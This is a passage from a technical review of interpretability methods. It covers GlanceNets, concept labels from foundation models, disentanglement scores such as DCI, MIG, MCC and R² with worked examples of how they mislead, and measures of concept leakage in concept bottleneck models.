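The argument shows convincingly that separating the factors is not enough to make an encoding readable. It gives less reason to think that D1 and D2, in exactly this form, distinguish readable encodings from unreadable ones. Experiments with users are needed to test whether people do better with encodings that score well on such conditions.

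### GlanceNets: training for alignment

An earlier paper by the same team turned a simpler version of the definition into a training method. The models in Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, combine a variational autoencoder with a concept bottleneck model:

1. The encoder turns a picture into latent variables and splits them into two groups. One group is for named concepts. The other holds whatever else the decoder needs to rebuild the picture.
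2. The decoder rebuilds the picture from both groups.
3. A linear classifier predicts the answer from the named concepts alone, so each concept's contribution is its value multiplied by a weight.
4. For pictures that come with concept labels, training also penalises the difference between the concept variables and the labels.
5. After training, the model rejects pictures that look unfamiliar.

Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction error, the classification error, the concept error weighted by γ, and a penalty on the latent variables weighted by β. The penalty works as in an ordinary variational autoencoder, except that each class has its own bell curve, whose centre is the prototype of the class.

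In the rejection step, a picture passes if the decoder can rebuild it well enough and its encoding lies close enough to some prototype. Marconato and colleagues set each threshold so that 95% of the training pictures pass it, which means at least 90% pass both. They illustrate the step with a model trained only on handwritten 4s and 5s. A 3 is rejected because its encoding is far from both prototypes, and an 8 is rejected because the decoder rebuilds it badly. The step is meant to prevent concept leakage, which they tested separately.

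The GlanceNets paper tested alignment by comparing GlanceNets with ordinary concept bottleneck models on dSprites, MPI3D (pictures of objects held by a robot arm) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities). Both models had the same encoder and the same number of latent variables. On each dataset, they were compared at five shares of training pictures with concept labels, from 1% to 100%, for a total of 15 comparisons. The alignment score was a linear version of DCI, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a unit helps to predict several factors.

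GlanceNets were better aligned in 13 of the 15 comparisons and had comparable classification accuracy in 14. The gap in alignment reached 15% on *dSprites*, was at least 8% on MPI3D, and was almost 8% on CelebA when every picture had labels. Labels for 1% of the pictures, which is still about 5,900 pictures for *dSprites*, were enough for both methods to align very well on the two artificial sets, but not on CelebA.

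This is good evidence that the method improves alignment with labelled factors, at least on these data sets. If anything, the CelebA test favoured the ordinary bottleneck models over GlanceNets, since Marconato and colleagues kept only the ten attributes that the ordinary models could fit well. They got the best alignment with β near 1, as in an ordinary variational autoencoder, and explain that the concept labels do what a larger β does in unsupervised training. The improvement therefore does not show that extra pressure towards disentanglement helps once labels are available.

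The experiments don't show alignment with people, because nobody used the concepts and the labels stood in for what a user understands. In their later paper, Marconato and colleagues list this as one of the method's two main downsides, along with the number of labels it needs.

### Concept labels from foundation models

Labels are expensive, so many recent bottleneck models get them from a foundation model, a large, broadly trained model that can be used for many tasks. A developer writes a list of concepts, such as "grey beak", and a model that handles both images and text rates how well each concept fits each picture. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested how this affects the concepts.

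The comparison covered five models. The standard bottleneck model learned from human labels. LaBo and the label-free bottleneck model used CLIP, which scores how well a caption matches an image. VLG-CBM used Grounding DINO, which looks for objects in an image that match a text description. The fifth, a simple baseline, sent a yes-or-no question about each concept to LLaVA-Phi3, a small chat model that accepts images. For each data set, all five used the same list of concepts: 42 for 3D Shapes, 39 for CelebA and 112 for the bird photographs in CUB.

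The quality of the labels varied between datasets. On the birds, Grounding DINO had a precision of 0.97 (the share of its "yes" labels that were right) and a recall of 0.90 (the share of true cases it found). On CelebA, the best labeller, LLaVA-Phi3, scored 0.69 and 0.67. On *3D Shapes*, CLIP scored only 0.32 and 0.30, even though the concepts were as simple as "red wall". Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial pictures were too different from the photographs these models had learned from.

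The table gives two scores for each model and data set, and higher is better for both. Concept accuracy is the reported area under the ROC curve, averaged over the concepts. Disentanglement is a DCI score based on a non-linear predictor, so it tests D1 but not D2.

| Model | Source of concept labels | *3D Shapes*: accuracy, disentanglement | CelebA: accuracy, disentanglement | CUB: accuracy, disentanglement |
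|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | People | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.75, 0.74 | 0.91, 0.75 |
| Baseline | LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.17, 0.20 | 0.51, 0.39 | 0.43, 0.27 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.31, 0.28 | 0.38, 0.28 | 0.25, 0.18 |
| Label-free | CLIP | 0.31, 0.28 | 0.41, 0.29 | 0.25, 0.19 |
| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.24, 0.24 | 0.32, 0.21 | 0.79, 0.60 |

Human labels gave the best concepts on every data set. Only VLG-CBM came close, and only on the birds, where its labels were most accurate. Models with poor concepts could still do well on the task. On *3D Shapes*, where the task was to say whether the picture contained a red pill-shaped object, the label-free model scored 0.96 out of 1, against 0.99 for the standard model, but its disentanglement was only 0.28. On CelebA, where the task was to predict a celebrity's gender, it scored 0.99 against the standard model's 0.95, although its concepts were far more mixed.

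The concept accuracies should be read with caution because most of the scores for machine-labelled concepts are well below 0.5, the area under the ROC curve that random guessing normally gives. Taken literally, these scores would mean that the models tend to rank pictures without a concept above pictures with it. The comparison between models is more trustworthy than the absolute values, because the disentanglement scores put the models in nearly the same order.

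Some of the mixing may come from how the labels were made. The baseline's prompt to LLaVA-Phi3 began with the picture's class, which for CelebA is the celebrity's gender. A model given the class can label a concept based on that instead of the picture, and "goatee" and "wearing lipstick" were among the baseline's most mixed concepts. The labelling models were also small, and image models have improved since, so the error rates are probably out of date. Better labels would still not guarantee alignment, because even with human labels the standard model reached a disentanglement of only about 0.75 on the two sets of real photographs.

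Later work has examined the design of the models as well as their labels. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent bottleneck models can bypass their concepts entirely, which would help to explain how models with poor concepts can still give good answers. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, 2026) takes its concepts from a trained network instead of choosing them beforehand. A sparse autoencoder extracts features from the network, and a multimodal language model names them and labels pictures with them. The resulting models predicted their concepts better than earlier ones did. That is an advantage if the aim is to describe what the network already encodes. But the person reading the explanation chose neither the concepts nor their names, so she still has to find out whether the feature named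 "grey beak" matches her own concept of a grey beak.

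## Scoring mixing against labelled factors, and when the scores mislead

The causal definition separates encodings that mix factors from those that don't, but it doesn't measure the degree of mixing. To compare networks, researchers use scores from 0 to 1. For the common scores, they run pictures through the encoder and compare its units with labels for every factor in each picture.

Different ways of making that comparison can give very different results. When colour and size are independent, encoder B gets 0.80 on one popular score, a perfect 1 on another and about 0.01 on a third.

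### DCI: which units help to predict each factor

Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams introduced DCI in 2018. The letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and each gets its own score. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Train one probe per factor to predict that factor from all the units.
2. Record how much each unit contributes to each prediction. Wij is the importance of unit i for factor j, scaled so that the importances for any one factor add up to 1.
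3. For disentanglement, divide each unit's importances by their sum to get its shares, Pi. The unit's score is 1 − H(Pi), where H is entropy with the number of factors as the base of the logarithm. The score is 1 if the unit matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. In the overall average, units with more total importance count for more.
4. For completeness, apply the same formula to each factor's importances across the units, with the number of units as the base.
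5. For informativeness, subtract the probe's prediction error from 1.

With encoder B, a linear probe can recover both factors exactly:

G1 = 2.86 M1 − 2.14 M2

G2 = −2.14 M1 + 2.86 M2

If we measure importance by absolute weight, M1 has 2.86 / (2.86 + 2.14) = 0.57 of the importance for colour and 0.43 for size, while M2 has 0.43 for colour and 0.57 for size. The entropy of a 57–43 split is 0.985 bits, so disentanglement is 1 − 0.985 = 0.015. Completeness is also 0.015, and informativeness is 1.

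The score of 0.015 means that each unit matters almost as much for one factor as for the other. DCI uses entropy, which lowers the score sharply for even a little mixing. A unit with 89% of its importance on one of two factors gets only 0.5, so a unit with a middling DCI score can still be fairly clean.

The result also depends on how one measures importance. Squaring encoder B's weights would raise its disentanglement from 0.015 to about 0.06. On real pictures the effect can be much larger. Eastwood and colleagues scored the raw pixels of MPI3D, the robot-arm pictures, treating each pixel value as a unit. Disentanglement was 0.22 with a neural network as the probe and 0.84 with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The same kind of forest gave the latent variables of a β-VAE only 0.39, though hardly anyone would call raw pixels more disentangled. With thousands of pixel values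 available, the forest probably used a few that each reveal one factor, such as a pixel on the wall that shows the background colour.

In the GlanceNets paper, Marconato and colleagues estimated alignment from the weights of a linear probe, but the entropy formula doesn't test whether the link between unit and factor is simple. With encoder C, a linear probe for colour still puts all its weight on the colour unit, so disentanglement is a perfect 1, and only the probe's informativeness shows that the link isn't simple.

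### How hard the information is to extract

DCI-ES adds explicitness and size to the three original scores. Explicitness measures how flexible a probe has to be before it predicts well. The researcher trains probes of increasing capacity, for example with deeper decision trees, and plots the prediction error against the capacity. The score is

explicitness = 1 − A / [½ × (highest capacity − lowest capacity) × (baseline error − best possible error)]

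where A is the area between the curve and the lowest error that any probe reaches on that encoding. Suppose that guessing the average colour every time gives an error of 1, and that probes with capacities 1, 2 and 3 have errors of 0.64, 0.2 and 0. Then A is 0.42 + 0.10 = 0.52, the divisor is 1, and explicitness is 0.48.

Encoder B gets an explicitness of 1, since the simplest probe is already perfect. An encoder that outputs the same number for every picture also gets 1, because a more flexible probe can't do better than a simple one. Explicitness therefore means little without the informativeness score.

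Size is the number of factors divided by the number of units. Eastwood and colleagues included it because larger encodings tend to be more explicit. On MPI3D, explicitness rose from 0.71 for an autoencoder with 7 units to 0.93 for one with 500.

They also tested which scores predict usefulness. Across 30 encodings and 14 simple prediction tasks, explicitness correlated at 0.96 with the performance of linear probes, while disentanglement and completeness correlated much more weakly. This weakens the claim that disentangled encodings are generally more useful to other programs, but leaves open whether they are more useful to a person who wants to read single units. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies most of DCI-ES to features extracted from language models.

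### The mutual information gap

The mutual information gap, or MIG, needs no probe. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, defined it for each factor G as

[ I(G; best unit) − I(G; second-best unit) ] / H(G)

and averaged the result over the factors. The "best" unit is the one that carries the most information about the factor.

Suppose colour and size each take only the values −1 and 1, with equal probability. With encoder A, the colour unit carries 1 bit about colour and the size unit carries none, so the MIG is 1. With encoder B, M1 takes four values (−1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4), one for each combination of colour and size. Each unit then carries the full bit about each factor, so the MIG is 0.

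Chen and colleagues subtracted the second-best unit's mutual information to penalise rotated encodings, in which several units each carry some information about a factor, and encodings that store a factor more than once. This makes MIG a measure of completeness. If one unit stores both hue and size as 10 × size + hue and the other unit is constant, the MIG is 1 although the only working unit mixes both factors. DCI disentanglement would be 0, given a probe flexible enough to decode the number. A later variant, MIG-sup, computes the gap for each unit, between the two factors it carries the most information about.

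For continuous factors, the score depends on how the information is estimated. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a large evaluation study, used 10,000 points and sorted each unit's values into 20 bins. If colour and size follow bell curves and the bins run from −4 to 4, encoder B's MIG is about 0.12 with 20 bins and 0.09 with 40, because finer bins increase the entropy in the divisor. With variational autoencoders, the researcher can use either the mean of each latent variable or a value drawn at random around it. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues computed the MIG both ways in 2026 and found that the noise in the drawn values lowers it.

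### MCC and R²

The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, pairs each factor with a different unit. It is the average absolute correlation in the best possible pairing:

MCC = (1/K) × max over pairings π of Σj |corr(Gj, Mπ(j))|

K is the number of factors. The usual version uses the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Another uses the rank correlation, which is perfect for any curve that always rises or always falls.

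For encoder B, M1 has a variance of 0.8² + 0.6² = 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with colour and 0.6 with size. M2 has a correlation of 0.6 with colour and 0.8 with size. Pairing M1 with colour and M2 with size gives an average of 0.80, and the opposite pairing gives 0.60, so the MCC is 0.80.

R² is the share of a factor's variance that a regression on all the units explains:

R² = 1 − (mean squared prediction error) / (variance of the factor)

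The regression is usually linear, and researchers average the result over the factors. Encoder B scores 1 because the two equations above recover both factors exactly.

| Encoder, with independent factors | MCC | R² (linear) | DCI disentanglement (linear weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: copies colour and size | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: blends colour and size | 0.80 | 1 | 0.01 |
| C: reverses the middle of the colour scale | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1 |

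(The values for encoder C assume that the factors follow bell curves. Its colour unit then has a correlation of 0.60 with colour and an R² of 0.36, while its size unit is perfect on both.)

The scores disagree because they penalize different faults. The probe behind R² can combine units freely, so R² cannot detect mixing that a linear rule can undo. DCI disentanglement falls when a unit helps to predict several factors, but curved or scrambled links don't lower it. MCC falls for both reasons, so an MCC of 0.80 does not show whether the units mix factors, as in encoder B, or distort a single factor, as in encoder C. Reporting all three scores would distinguish the two encoders.

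Papers often report only one score. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis, two fields that try to recover factors from data. MCC was the main score in 25 of them, R² in 9 and DCI in 2. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) still uses MCC to check the recovery of single factors and R² to check the recovery of groups of factors.

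### When colour and size are correlated

Now suppose that redder balls also tend to be larger, with a correlation of 0.9. Encoder B's rules stay the same, but the correlation between M1 and colour becomes

(0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9) / √(0.8² + 0.6² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9) = 1.34 / 1.365 = 0.98

The result for M2 and size is the same, so the MCC rises from 0.80 to 0.98. Most of M1's size component now also tracks colour, because size is correlated with colour. An encoder that dropped colour and stored size in both units would still have an MCC of (1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.95.

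M1 does predict colour well in this collection, but enlarging a ball without repainting it still changes M1 exactly as much as before.

R² stays at 1 and the DCI result stays at 0.01, because the equations that recover the factors haven't changed. This holds only if the units have no noise. With noisy units, correlated factors can also help predict each other, which changes the weights.

### Earlier comparisons of the scores

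Researchers knew well before 2026 that the scores disagree. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) trained β-VAEs with 36 settings on each of two image datasets and ranked the models by each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some were partly reversed. Two people looking for the most disentangled model could therefore have picked different ones, even with scores meant to measure the same property.

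The same team then replaced the trained models with formulas, so that they knew what each score should be. In one test with eight factors, they gradually blended each factor into a neighbouring unit. The score from the original β-VAE paper stayed perfect even when every unit was an equal blend of two factors. This score uses a linear classifier, trained on the differences between the encodings of paired pictures to identify which factor has the same value in both. The classifier can identify each factor from a distinct combination of two units, so it can be accurate even when no unit encodes a single factor. Zhang and Sugiyama found the same weakness with a rotated encoder, which got 0.96 on this score but 0.40 on DCI disentanglement and 0.17 on MIG.

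Carbonneau and colleagues also tested encodings that store a factor more than once. MIG was 0 whether the encoder made two copies or four. DCI completeness was a perfect 1 when computed with lasso, a linear method that pushes small weights to zero, because lasso kept one copy and discarded the rest. With a random forest, completeness fell from 0.7 for two copies to 0.4 for four, as it should.

They concluded that DCI with a random forest was the best all-round choice, though it was the slowest to compute and needed careful tuning. They did not test MCC.

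They also think a good score should not penalise an encoding for being rotated, but MIG does so by design. The symmetry-based and causal definitions of disentanglement also disagree about whether rotation should matter. The penalty makes sense for interpretability if people read single units directly, but not if a method first translates the units for them.

### A stress test with constructed encoders

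In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi and colleagues built a systematic test from such scattered failures. The paper came out in February 2026, and they presented it in August at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

They drew factor values at random and computed the units from them with their own formulas instead of training encoders, so any wrong score came from the scoring method and not from training. Most tests used 1,000 samples and five factors, and averaged the scores over five runs. Some of the constructed encoders copied the factors, applied nonlinear functions such as cubing to them, blended them as encoder B does, or left some out. Others had more units than factors, and their units held copies, blends, or several partial codes for each factor, such as its sine and cosine. A final kind produced random noise.

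Joshi and colleagues say that a good score should have four properties:

1. It depends on the encoder and not on how the factors are correlated.
2. It is perfect if the encoding keeps every factor that can vary freely, and lower if one is missing.
3. It doesn't change when an encoder uses more units to store the same factors equally well.
4. It is close to 0 for noise.

None of the scores they tested has all four. The table gives their verdicts.

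| Score | Unaffected by correlation | Detects lost factors | Unaffected by extra units | Near 0 for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | no | no | no | no |
| R² | yes | partly | no | yes |
| DCI disentanglement | partly | partly | no | partly |
| MIG | no | no | no | partly |

The MCC of blended encodings rose as high as 0.97 as the correlation between factors increased. Joshi and colleagues also worked out how the MCC of a symmetric blend like encoder B varies with that correlation. It approaches 1 as the correlation approaches 1 or −1, with a minimum in between. For encoder B, the minimum is 0.66, at a correlation of −0.75, so the same encoder can score anywhere from 0.66 to almost 1 depending on how the factors are correlated in the pictures.

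MIG was wrong in the other direction. For an encoder that copied every factor perfectly, it fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation rose to 0.99. The gap shrinks because the size unit then carries almost as much information about colour as the colour unit does.

DCI disentanglement was near 0 for almost any blend. Joshi and colleagues count this as a false negative, because all the factors are still recoverable and a useless encoding would also score near 0. That criticism is fair if the goal is to recover the factors in any form. But for people who want to read single units, a very low score for encoder B is roughly right, and DCI's separate informativeness score shows that the information is still there.

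They set the strength of the blend by varying its condition number, which measures how unevenly the blend stretches different directions, and so how sensitive undoing it is to small errors. The condition number doesn't measure how much each unit mixes the factors. Encoder D, the rotation, has a condition number of 1, the lowest possible, and encoder B has 7, yet with independent factors both get an MCC of 0.80 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.01.

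In another test, the encoder kept perfect copies of some of the ten factors and dropped the rest. MCC was 1.0 even when only one factor was left, because the score was averaged only over matched pairs of factors and encoder outputs. Dividing by the total number of factors would have given 0.1 in that case. R² fell along with the share of factors kept.

Joshi and colleagues report conflicting results for DCI disentanglement. They prove that the score stays at 1 however many factors the encoder drops, since no unit is important for a missing factor, and they repeat this in their summary. Yet in their detailed results for the same test, the score declines steadily. The scaling of the importances may explain the difference. Eastwood and colleagues scale the importances for each factor to add up to 1, even if the probe predicts that factor no better than chance. If the encoder keeps only one of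 ten factors, in a single unit, that unit then gets the full importance for all ten, and disentanglement is 0. Without that scaling, the nine missing factors have almost no weight and the score is 1. Two papers could therefore report opposite DCI disentanglement scores for the same encoder.

An encoder loses no information by dropping a factor that the remaining factors determine. When the dropped factor was the cube of another, R² and DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1. But when it depended on two others together, as voltage depends on current and resistance, every score except MCC fell, even though no information had been lost. MCC did not fall, but it had not fallen when information really was lost either.

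With twice as many units as factors, the scores still separated blended encoders from clean ones, but they became misleading with more units. Joshi and colleagues found that the DCI disentanglement of a linear blend rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the units were as mixed as before. They don't fully explain the rise. A plausible reason is that, among fifty random blends of five factors, a few will happen to lean strongly towards one factor. The probe can rely on those and give the others little weight, much as the random forest probably did with raw pixels. If so, the score mainly reflects the few units the probe relies on and is a poor guide to how mixed a typical unit is.

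MCC was misleading in the opposite direction when the encoder split each factor over several units. No unit mixed factors and every factor was still fully recoverable, but MCC fell from about 0.85 with two units per factor to about 0.65 with ten because no single unit was enough to match a whole factor. Only plain copies left all the main scores unchanged.

These results matter for sparse autoencoders, which by design have far more features than anyone has labelled concepts.

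### Why noise can get a high score

In the study, pure noise scored an MCC of 0.83 in a test with half as many units as samples, because MCC uses the best of many chance correlations.

Two unrelated variables almost never have a correlation of exactly 0 in a limited sample. With n samples, the typical size of a chance correlation is about 1/√n, or 0.22 for 20 samples. A correlation stronger than 0.44 then turns up about 5% of the time. But if a factor can be paired with any of ten noise units, the chance that at least one of them passes 0.44 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. MCC picks the best pairing and averages the winners. With m units, Joshi and colleagues estimate the result for noise as roughly

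√(2 ln m / n)

Chance matches don't inflate R² because the regression is fitted on 80% of the samples and tested on the other 20%. MCC could be protected in a similar way by choosing the pairs on one half of the samples and measuring their correlations on the other half.

The score of 0.83 does not apply to every test with the same ratio of units to samples. For 10 units and 20 samples, the formula gives 0.48, and Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap between this and the observed score to the formula's inaccuracy for small numbers. For 500 units and 1,000 samples, which is the same ratio, the formula gives only 0.11. They argue that the ratio determines how badly noise inflates MCC, and they warn against any ratio above 0.1, which is common when people study a language model with 4,096 units and a few hundred samples. But for 4,096 units and 400 samples, a ratio of about 10, their formula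 gives 0.20, which is still far too high for noise but well below 0.83. The formula depends much more on the number of samples than on the number of units, so very small samples are the main danger.

Some scores can mislead even with large samples. Carbonneau and colleagues computed DCI on eight units of pure noise with 20,000 samples. Disentanglement and completeness both came out above 0.3 with lasso, but close to 0 with a random forest. The lasso probe predicted nothing, but its weights were still slightly uneven, and DCI turns weights into shares no matter how small they are.

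### What to do about it

The easiest remedy is a noise baseline. Joshi and colleagues advise recomputing every score on a random encoder with the same number of units, samples and factors. An MCC of 0.6 means little if the random encoder gets 0.5, but a good deal if it gets 0.05. The baseline also reveals the lasso problem, which a rule about sample size would miss.

They also recommend using far more samples than units, with at least ten samples per unit for MCC. DCI disentanglement and R² need about 500 samples to stabilize in the harder cases, and MIG could not be computed with 50 samples.

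Using several scores is safer than relying on one. If there are as many units as factors and the factors are independent, Joshi and colleagues consider MCC, R² and DCI disentanglement reliable, as long as the reader remembers what each one allows. If there are more units than factors, they advise using several scores and comparing the encoder with one that has as many units as factors. Carbonneau and colleagues also recommend reporting each factor separately, because an average can hide one badly mixed factor among several clean ones, and repeating the measurement, because some scores involve random sampling.

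Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors. R² is a good way to check whether the factors are recoverable, but not to detect mixing. A better solution is to remove the correlation from the test pictures, which is easy with dSprites or 3D Shapes but may be impossible with photographs.

The stress test leaves out learned encoders, encoders with random output such as variational autoencoders, and discrete factors. The failures that follow from arithmetic still apply to learned encoders, since a linear blend gets the same inflated MCC whether a person or a training run produced it. It's still unknown how often trained networks resemble the constructed cases, although the conflicting rankings of the 36 β-VAEs suggest that the disagreement isn't confined to artificial examples. The lack of discrete factors matters more for concept bottleneck models, because most of their concepts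 are yes-or-no labels. Researchers have developed separate scores to measure concept leakage in those models.

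## Concept leakage and how it is measured

In a concept bottleneck model, concept leakage is information in a concept's unit beyond what the concept's true value would carry. It can occur even when the model predicts the concept perfectly. The unit usually outputs a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as "yes". Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 the number falls, so the exact value can encode other information.

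Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, illustrate the problem with a model that learns two yes-or-no concepts, c1 and c2, and a label y that is 1 if at least one of them is present (y = c1 OR c2). Suppose that the concepts are independent and that each is present in half of the pictures. A leaky unit for c1 might then give these outputs:

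| c1 | c2 | Label y | Output of the unit for c1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The output is always on the correct side of 0.5, so the accuracy for c1 is 100%. But the output also reveals the label, which is 0 if the output is 0.1 and 1 otherwise. The true value of c1 reveals less, because the label can be either 0 or 1 when c1 is absent.

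Leakage causes trouble when someone edits the unit. Suppose the rest of the network has learned to ignore c2's unit and to answer 1 whenever c1's unit exceeds 0.25, and that it makes no mistakes. A user looks at a picture that contains only c2, sees that c1's unit is at 0.4, and sets it to 0 because c1 is absent. Her correction is accurate, but it turns a right answer into a wrong one. If she corrects every unit for every picture, accuracy drops from 100% to 75%.

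### How researchers found it

Two papers drew attention to leakage in 2021. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues trained a bottleneck model on handwritten 4s and 5s, with one concept for each digit. They used its two concept units to sort all the other digits into odd and even. The results were clearly better than guessing, although units that register only 4s and 5s should be useless for this task.

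In the other paper, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues examined which pixels influence each concept prediction. According to Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), they showed that a concept predictor can be accurate without relying only on features of that concept. This problem is related to leakage but not quite the same, because a model that recognises a crow by its beak can correctly report black wings even if the wing unit carries no other information.

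Marconato and colleagues repeated the digit experiment in their paper on GlanceNets. They measured leakage as 2 × |accuracy − ½|, which is 0% for random guessing and 100% for perfect answers. An ordinary bottleneck model had a leakage of about 28%, which corresponds to sorting about 64% of the digits correctly.

Another test used *dSprites*. During training, the models learned shape, size and rotation from pictures in which the shape was always near the centre. In the test pictures, the shape's position varied, and the label depended only on whether it was close to one corner. None of the labelled concepts describes position, but the ordinary bottleneck model leaked 80%, equivalent to 90% accuracy. A GlanceNet leaked almost nothing, because it rejected nearly all the off-centre pictures as unfamiliar and gave them random labels. With the rejection step switched off, it leaked 98%.

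Rejection therefore stops the model from answering but does not remove the leakage from its units. On *dSprites*, GlanceNets were better aligned than ordinary bottleneck models but leaked more without rejection, so alignment on familiar pictures evidently doesn't guarantee alignment on unfamiliar ones.

Marconato and colleagues attribute both results to factors that never vary in the training pictures. The model isn't trained to ignore these factors, and extra labels for the other factors don't help. In the digit experiment, extra labels may even increase leakage, because being a 4 or a 5 implies not being any other digit. A unit that tracks "4" more closely therefore also carries more information about the digits the model has never seen.

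### Leakage as a gain over guessing

In their later paper, Marconato and colleagues turned such tests into a general definition. They take a label Y that depends only on factors the units should not encode, and compare two predictors. One sees the units and the other sees nothing. Leakage, written Λ, is the difference between their best possible scores:

Λ = (best average log-likelihood with the units) − (best average log-likelihood without them)

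The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the correct label. If two labels are equally common, the best uninformed predictor gives each a probability of ½ and scores −1 bit. Suppose another predictor uses the units to choose the correct label 90% of the time, and always gives its chosen label a probability of 0.9. Its average score is 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or −0.47 bits, so Λ, the difference between the two scores, is 0.53 bits.

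The definition also requires intervening on the hidden factors. Otherwise, a unit that encodes only its own factor would appear to leak whenever that factor was correlated with the hidden ones.

Marconato and colleagues prove that leakage lies between two amounts of mutual information:

I(M; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(G; Y)

M stands for the units and G for the hidden factors. The upper bound means that the units can't contain more information about the label than the hidden factors do. If the encoder always gives the same output for the same picture, Λ equals the lower bound.

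Their next step is wrong. They cite the data-processing inequality, which says that processing data cannot add information, and infer that I(M; Y) ≥ I(M; G). From this they conclude that leakage can be zero only if the units contain no information about the hidden factors. But the label is computed from the hidden factors, so the units cannot reveal more about the label than about those factors. The inequality therefore runs the other way:

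I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; G)

The error is in the preprint, and Marconato and colleagues repeat it in the journal version.

A simple case shows why the direction matters. Suppose a shape unit also records whether the shape is in the left or right half of the picture, and that all four quarters are equally likely. The label is 1 for the top right and bottom left quarters and 0 for the other two. Someone who reads "right half" from the unit still has to guess the label, so Λ is 0, even though the unit carries 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the quarter. If the label were "right half" instead, the same unit would have a leakage of 1 bit.

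Units with no information about the hidden factors can't leak, whatever the label, so an aligned encoding is free of leakage, as Marconato and colleagues say. But measuring zero leakage for one label doesn't show that the units contain no information about the hidden factors. A stricter test would try to predict those factors directly, which in this example means predicting the quarter.

The definition is also relevant to a disagreement about what causes leakage. Marton Havasi and colleagues (2022) described a model that has to tell cats from dogs using only "tail" and "fur", which both animals have. They attributed leakage to representing yes-or-no concepts with continuous units. Marconato and colleagues attribute it to the failure to separate these concepts from whatever does distinguish the animals. The two explanations are compatible, since a continuous unit can carry extra information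 and poor separation lets that information into the unit.

### The impurity scores OIS and NIS

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues argued in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) that disentanglement scores are poorly suited to measuring concept leakage. These scores usually assume one number per concept, but some bottleneck models use several. Some scores require a known process for generating pictures from concepts. They also count any dependence between concepts as a fault, although many bird attributes naturally occur together, and they can miss information hidden in small differences between a unit's values.

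To demonstrate the last point, the team built two sets of units for five mildly correlated concepts. In the pure set, a unit took a random value between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In the impure set, they divided each of these ranges into 16 narrow bands, one for each combination of the other four concepts. The exact value of any single unit then showed which of the five concepts were present.

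| Score | Pure units | Impure units |
|---|---|---|
| DCI disentanglement (higher is better) | 0.9999 | 0.9950 |
| OIS (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| NIS (lower is better) | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The mutual information gap was also nearly perfect for both sets. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating mutual information. For example, the common estimate with 20 bins would put every value from 0 to 0.05 in one bin, which would erase the hidden code. DCI probably misses the code because a probe that can read each concept from its own unit doesn't have to use the other units.

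OIS, the oracle impurity score, measures what each unit could reveal:

1. For every pair of concepts i and j, train a small network to predict concept j from the unit for concept i. Record the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.
2. Do the same with the true value of concept i in place of its unit.
3. Subtract the second set of results from the first, square the differences, add them up and take the square root.
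4. Multiply by 2/k, where k is the number of concepts, so that the score runs from 0 to 1.

In the OR example, the leaky unit for c1 predicts c2 with an area of 0.875, while the true value of c1 gives only 0.5. If the unit for c2 is clean, the other differences are zero and OIS is 0.375.

Step 2 is the main advance over the disentanglement scores because it allows for concepts that are genuinely correlated. But OIS depends on how accurately the small networks predict. With perfect prediction, the impure units would have scored about 0.75 instead of the 0.23 that the team measured. And because OIS squares the differences, missing information raises the score as much as extra information does, so a unit that is merely inaccurate looks impure.

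The niche impurity score (NIS) detects information spread over several units. For each concept, it sets aside the units whose correlation with the concept exceeds a threshold and tests how well the remaining units predict the concept. It averages the results over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means the remaining units predict the concepts no better than chance. Unlike OIS, NIS does not correct for correlations between the true concepts, which is probably why even the pure units scored 0.66.

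The scores did detect some faults that accuracy missed. In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues gave 75% of the *dSprites* training pictures a background colour that matched their class. On clean test pictures, the model recognised concepts about as well as one trained without the colours, but it predicted the class poorly. Both impurity scores were higher for the model trained with the colours, which suggests that its concept units had also encoded the background.

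Another experiment compared two models with fairly similar accuracy. One represented concepts as probabilities, and the other used logits, the raw numbers a network computes before converting them to values between 0 and 1. Correcting randomly chosen concepts improved the first model's answers but made the second's much worse. The logit model again had higher impurity scores.

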